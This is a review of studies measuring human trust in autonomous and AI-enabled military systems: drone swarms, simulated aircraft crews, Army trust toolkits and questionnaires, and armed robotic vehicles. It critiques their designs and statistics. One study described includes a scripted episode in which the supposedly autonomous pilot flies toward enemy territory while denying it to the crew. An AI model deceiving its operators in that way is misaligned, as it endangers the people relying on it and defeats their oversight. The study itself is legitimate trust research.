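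Mator, Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and their colleagues looked for the effect in experienced fighter pilots. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that 13 pilots each flew six missions with four drones in a cockpit simulator. In four of the missions, one drone made an error. In Mator and Piper's design, it lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error before a controller told them about it. At the end of each mission, they picked one drone to strike a ground target, then rated their trust in the drones and the mental effort each had required.

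The faulty drone did not significantly lower trust in the other three. Pilots found it more demanding to work with than the reliable drones, and they reported less workload with drones they trusted more. Giving the drones two different names, to suggest two different types, had no detectable effect on trust.

These results are good evidence that experienced pilots can tell a faulty drone from a sound one, but weaker evidence that distrust of one drone doesn't spread to the others. If the researchers compared each pilot's average rating of the sound drones with and without a faulty one present, with 13 pilots they would have only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. The fault was also mild. A drone that drifts out of formation and recovers gives a pilot little reason to worry about the rest. A more serious fault, such as firing at the wrong building, might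 make pilots distrust the other drones too. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and that other researchers need to replicate the findings elsewhere.

Pilots' choice of a drone for the strike could not have revealed contagion, because they had to pick one of the four even if they had lost some trust in all of them. Giving pilots the option of making the strike themselves would have been a better test.

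It is also unclear why these results differ from Keller and Rice's. The pilots had more experience than the students who usually take part in such experiments, but the task, the machines and the errors also differed. Testing students and pilots in the same simulator would help separate these explanations.

### Aircraft crews with a hidden human pilot

The pilots in the fighter study supervised their drones. Researchers at Arizona State University and elsewhere have studied crews in which the machine is supposed to be a colleague. For *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues recruited 44 people to form 22 crews, each of which had to photograph a series of targets with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. In each crew, one participant planned the route as navigator and another operated the camera as photographer. They believed the pilot was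 a computer program, but it was a trained experimenter in another room, a Wizard of Oz arrangement. All three communicated by text message, and the pilot used a script and a restricted vocabulary.

The crews flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. From the second mission on, they had to deal with display failures and with times when the pilot misunderstood messages or did not anticipate what the crew needed. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory while denying it. Participants filled in a 25-item questionnaire after each session. The researchers had adapted it from one that Roger Mayer and Mark Gavin designed for trust between people, so its items covered willingness to be vulnerable, for instance by giving a teammate a critical task without being able to monitor it.

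People trusted their human teammates more than they trusted the pilot. On the question about a critical task, the average was 3.63 for the human teammate and 2.67 for the pilot. They also wished more strongly for a way to monitor the pilot (4.18) than the teammate (3.30). Trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second. These interpretations hold only if 5 means strong agreement, but the paper defines 1 as "strongly agree" in one place and "strongly disagree" in another.

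McNeese and colleagues plausibly attribute the fall in trust to experience with the pilot. But the second questionnaire came soon after the cyberattack, in which the pilot deceived the crew, so some of the fall may be a reaction to the last ten minutes rather than to the whole session. Another questionnaire just before the attack would have separated the two effects.

The researchers then sorted the crews into low, medium and high performers and concluded that low performers trusted the pilot less than both other groups. Their table supports only part of this conclusion. It lists one question about the pilot, which asked whether people would tell the pilot about their own mistakes. Low performers averaged 3.31 and medium performers 4.35, a significant difference, but the high performers' average of 3.79 was not significantly different from either. Comparing three groups on 25 questions gives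 75 possible comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance.

Even a clear difference would not show that trust improved performance. The researchers sorted the crews by how many failures each overcame, so low performers had seen more problems go unsolved, which is a good reason to trust the pilot less. McNeese and colleagues acknowledge that whether trust affects performance or the reverse is an open question, but elsewhere in the paper they write that low trust causes performance problems.

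### Measuring trust from who sends messages

*Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) appears to analyse the same experiment, since the number of crews, the participants' ages and the procedure all match. The two papers should therefore not count as independent evidence. A factor analysis of the 25 questions gave one factor for trust in the pilot and another for willingness to be vulnerable to teammates. Only trust in the pilot fell between sessions.

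Demir and colleagues also wanted a measure that did not require asking people questions. For every minute of a mission, they recorded whether each crew member had sent a message (1) or not (0), then looked for repeated patterns. The table shows invented data for six minutes.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pilot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
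| Photographer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two minutes match if each of the three members did the same thing in both. Here minutes 1, 3 and 6 match each other, and minute 2 matches minute 4. Four of the 15 possible pairs match, so the *recurrence rate* is 27%. *Determinism* is the share of matches that belong to a repeated sequence. Minutes 3 and 4 repeat the sequence in minutes 1 and 2, which accounts for two of the four matches, so determinism is 50%. The length of the longest repeated sequence, two minutes here, measures stability.

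Crews with a higher recurrence rate reported more trust in the pilot but recovered from fewer of its failures. Demir and colleagues explain that the crew could correct the pilot only by persistently sending it the right information, and that ordinary back-and-forth did not help when the pilot was communicating incorrectly. Crews recovered best from the pilot's failures when their trust in it was moderate. This may be because too much trust delays people from noticing an error, while too little discourages them from working with the pilot to fix it.

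Such patterns explained only 16% of the variation in trust in the pilot, which is too little to support the suggestion by Demir and colleagues that they can serve as objective measures of trust. The researchers also treated every answer as independent, although the two people in a crew shared the same message record and each answered twice. And because they averaged the patterns over a whole session, the results cannot be used to tell whether messages change at the moment trust does.

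### Information nobody asked for

How often people volunteer information might be a more specific sign of trust. In Bhatti, Demir and colleagues' *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, 30 new crews flew one mission without failures and four with failures, again with a hidden human pilot. Two experimenters counted the messages in which someone sent a teammate useful information without being asked, and their counts agreed well. Participants rated their trust in each teammate after the first and last missions.

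Once failures began, people volunteered more information to each other and to the pilot. According to the paper's abstract, trust between the humans also rose, while trust in the pilot fell. Volunteering information therefore rose with trust between people but not with trust in the machine. One sentence in the results conflicts with the abstract, reporting that the navigator's trust in the photographer was significantly higher before the failures than after.

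The finding about the machine is more useful for experimenters. The navigator sent the pilot more unrequested information than anyone else sent or received, probably because the pilot needed it to fly and was making mistakes. A log of messages alone could have made this look like growing trust, but people can help a machine, just as they can check it, to compensate for its weaknesses.

The comparison between human and machine was also uneven, because the pilot's script never let it volunteer information. Bhatti and colleagues define trust partly as the expectation that teammates will share information before anyone asks, and participants had little reason to expect this from a pilot that never did it. Testing a second version that sometimes volunteered information would show whether people trust such a machine more. The failures also always came after the normal mission, so practice may explain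 part of the increase in messages.

### The Army's trust toolkit

No single one of these measures is enough for a team, so Andrea Krausman and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory assembled a toolkit of five kinds:

- questionnaires on trust in people and in technology
- communication: who talks to whom, how often and in what words
- bodily signals such as heart rate and breathing
- behaviour, including eye movements and use of the controls
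- facial expressions

The toolkit covers the periods before, during and after a team's work. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the software developed from it. The first version had modules for only the first two kinds of measure. The questionnaire module offers about 40 options, including Jian's and Schaefer's scales, and the experimenter chooses which ones each participant answers at each stage.

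The communication module draws a timeline of who spoke on which radio channel. In one example with simulated data, a single crew member accounts for 92% of the messages on the command channel over 23 seconds. The module can also draw the crew as a network and calculate each member's betweenness centrality, which is high for people who link crew members that don't talk to each other directly. Such a person may pass on most of the crew's news about a robot and so strongly influence everyone's trust in it. Another tool sorts the crew's words into categories, but it requires a transcript, and Neubauer and colleagues note that automatic speech recognition had been inaccurate in the laboratory's earlier experiments.

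The software displays high trust in green and low trust in red, so a crew that blindly trusts a failing robot would appear green. Neubauer and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that a later version could use red for trust that is too high or too low. That version would also need data on how well the robot is performing, which none of the five kinds of measure records.

### A Pentagon centre for calibrated trust

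The US Defense Department created the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023. According to GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness*, the center helps the armed forces evaluate the trustworthiness of military AI as they begin to use more of it. It works with all the services and studies operators as well as machines. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), in April 2025 Andrew Mellinger and three co-authors published the center's guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons, which covers both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust.

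An Army laboratory set out to measure soldiers' trust in such weapons for CaTE. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data collected from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with those expected in 2030 and 2040 |
| Demonstration | 10 | Watched and handled four drone systems over two days |
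| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with a simulated armed drone and armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Tried new systems over three weeks, with simulated munitions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used the four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or trained with the armed robot (6) |

The researchers used published trust scales but thought them too general for weapons in battle, so they also wrote their own questionnaire with advice from soldiers at West Point. It asked whether soldiers would prefer an AI or a human "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire, staying concealed and not firing on their own side. The answers were a mix of ratings from 1 to 5, true or false choices and short explanations.

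The questionnaire did not work as intended. A factor analysis of data from three of the events produced four factors. Three made some sense: following the mission plan, danger or negligence, and comparison with a human soldier. The fourth consisted of favourable questions about trust that loaded negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blame questions that were confusing or covered two things at once.

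The problem may lie in the data as much as in the questions. The three events involved at most 67 soldiers, a small sample for a four-factor analysis. The soldiers also judged different machines, which can distort the correlations between answers. Asking a few hundred soldiers the questions about one machine, even in a simulation, would better show whether the scale works.

Mezzacappa and colleagues also spent a month with soldiers, from before their training to the end of the force-on-force exercise. They attached audio recorders to uniforms, clipped cameras to operators and filmed the planning, missions and subsequent reviews. These recordings could show what soldiers say about a drone when nobody is asking them to rate it. The researchers were still analysing the recordings in 2025, and their paper describes methods but reports no trust scores from any of the events.

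### Gunnery crews who did it by hand

An earlier Army trial, held in 2020 at Fort Carson, Colorado, does report trust scores. Soldiers in a modified armoured vehicle controlled armed robotic vehicles during live-fire gunnery. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) covers 12 soldiers, eight of whom were operators or gunners for the robotic vehicles. The four robotic-vehicle crews reached a qualifying score in 23 of their 28 engagements. Two of the crews qualified every time, accounting for 14 of the 23.

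Despite these good scores, the operators of the robotic vehicles rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at an average of 1.57 out of 7, and the gunners rated it at 3.50. The soldiers told the researchers that they worried about safety and reliability, and that the systems did not always make clear what had gone wrong. Even after substantial training, they did many tasks manually, so the good scores reflect their gunnery more than the autonomy.

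The averages come from very few people. They are consistent with seven answers from operators and six from gunners. Only eight soldiers crewed the robotic vehicles, so some probably answered more than once. Low ratings from one crew could change either average considerably.

Brewer and colleagues noticed that gunners rated the vehicle's self-driving poorly even though they did not use it, and suggested that the operators may have influenced them. That would be an example of trust spreading within a crew. But the gunners may also have seen the self-driving fail, or rated it poorly because they knew the vehicle had to drive slowly in that mode. Asking each gunner what they had seen and what they had heard from the operator would help distinguish these explanations.

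The researchers also analysed transcripts of four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", usually made up 6–8% of the language, but only about 4% in the run with the lowest score. In ordinary writing and conversation, the figure is about 2.7%. Brewer and colleagues think such words might indicate how well a team is functioning, and perhaps trust. A simpler explanation is that a crew that finds few targets talks less about seeing them.

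### Fitting the questions to the machine

Part of the Army's difficulty with its questionnaire is common to trust scales. A general scale leaves out what matters in a particular job, while a new scale for each job has no track record. Arizona State University's instrument, MATRIX, is designed to avoid both problems by keeping the same criteria and adapting their wording. *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems* (Lee, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 items in six groups that cover, for example, whether a machine detects that its user has missed something and whether it communicates its limits in time.

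For each item, people rate how useful the behaviour would be in their task and how often the machine does it, and the two ratings together determine the score. A machine that never points out missed information gets the top score of 4 if that behaviour is irrelevant to the task, while one that rarely anticipates such misses gets only 1 if anticipating them would be useful. The same machine can therefore score well in one job and badly in another. A general scale would show this difference only if people's overall opinion of the machine changed.

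Lee and colleagues designed an experiment in which 110 people use a language model to search hundreds of news documents for a terrorist plot. The experiment compares a model that responds well to the user's needs with one that does not. In pilot data, the responsive model scored higher and people agreed more closely about it. The pilot also showed signs that some participants had copied and pasted their answers, a risk in any online study that relies on written responses.

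MATRIX measures what people think of the machine's behaviour, so it is closer to perceived trustworthiness than to trust. The experiment is meant to show, among other things, how MATRIX scores relate to trust and to performance. Until it does, a tester should use MATRIX alongside a trust scale.

The Defense Department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which the department posted in February 2026, describes its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

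### What changes outside the laboratory

**Few people, who influence each other.** Field trials use whole crews or platoons, whose members see the same failures and talk about them. Their ratings resemble each other, so each one adds less information than an independent rating would. A standard formula estimates how much less:

effective number of people = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of people, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between groups. In the force-on-force exercise, 11 members of one platoon rated the same drone throughout. If ρ were 0.3, their ratings would provide about as much information as those of three soldiers from different platoons. At the same ρ, 44 people in 22 crews of two would provide about as much as 34 people from separate crews. For the same number of soldiers, a tester learns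 more from several small crews than from one large platoon.

Soldiers near a live weapon have something to lose, as Mayer's definition of trust requires. But safety rules then prevent the tester from staging dangerous failures or interrupting with questions. Soldiers may also be under orders to use the machine or not to use it, so a log of use should record whether they had a choice.

Engineers at a field trial fix software faults as they find them. If soldiers rate their trust in a drone on Monday, engineers update its software on Tuesday, and the soldiers give it a higher rating on Friday, the rise could come from the update, the extra practice or a lucky run. The tester should persuade the engineers to save updates for planned breaks. The tester should also collect ratings just before and after each break, and treat every version as a different machine.

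**Uncontrolled failures.** In the Army's live-fire event, the researchers assigned soldiers to three groups, each with a drone meant to succeed at a different rate. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot malfunctioned too, and only four of its six soldiers finished a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues reasonably treat the broken drones as useful information about trust, but the breakages limited the comparison they had planned. A tester can still compare each soldier's trust ratings with what that soldier saw, if there is a log of it.

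A private may hesitate to criticise a weapon that an officer has just praised. In an aviation experiment summarised in Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, first officers took longer to decide to oppose a captain than to go along with him. The participants were trainees with almost no flying experience, so the effect may be smaller among professionals, and it may not carry over from landing an aircraft to answering a questionnaire. Still, researchers can easily guard against it by having soldiers answer alone, before the group review, on forms that go directly to a researcher outside their chain of command.

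### What a tester can still conclude

A small field trial can show that a problem exists. If even one operator cannot tell why the robot has stopped, the display has a fault worth fixing. Interviews and recordings are often enough to find such problems, and they can reveal reasons for distrust that researchers did not think to include in a questionnaire.

A field trial can show a consistent change within a group. Suppose that 10 of the 11 soldiers in a platoon rate a drone lower after a company-level mission than before it. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. This is strong evidence that trust fell in that platoon, but because the soldiers' ratings are not independent, it is poor evidence that trust would fall in another. The log and the soldiers' explanations may suggest a cause, which the tester can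 check with the next platoon.

Field trials are much less useful for estimating how much soldiers in general trust a machine, or whether they trust one version more than another. They also rarely provide enough attempts to judge calibration. For example, eight accurate drops out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

Those questions need more trials under controlled conditions, and field data can make such trials more realistic. Mezzacappa and colleagues based their virtual environment on the terrain of the table-top exercise and on errors that soldiers and machines had made in both that exercise and the force-on-force exercise. A tester can also replay a real failure to many crews in a simulator, varying only its timing or the explanation on the display. If these crews react quite differently from the soldiers who saw the original failure, the simulation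 is probably missing something that mattered in the field.
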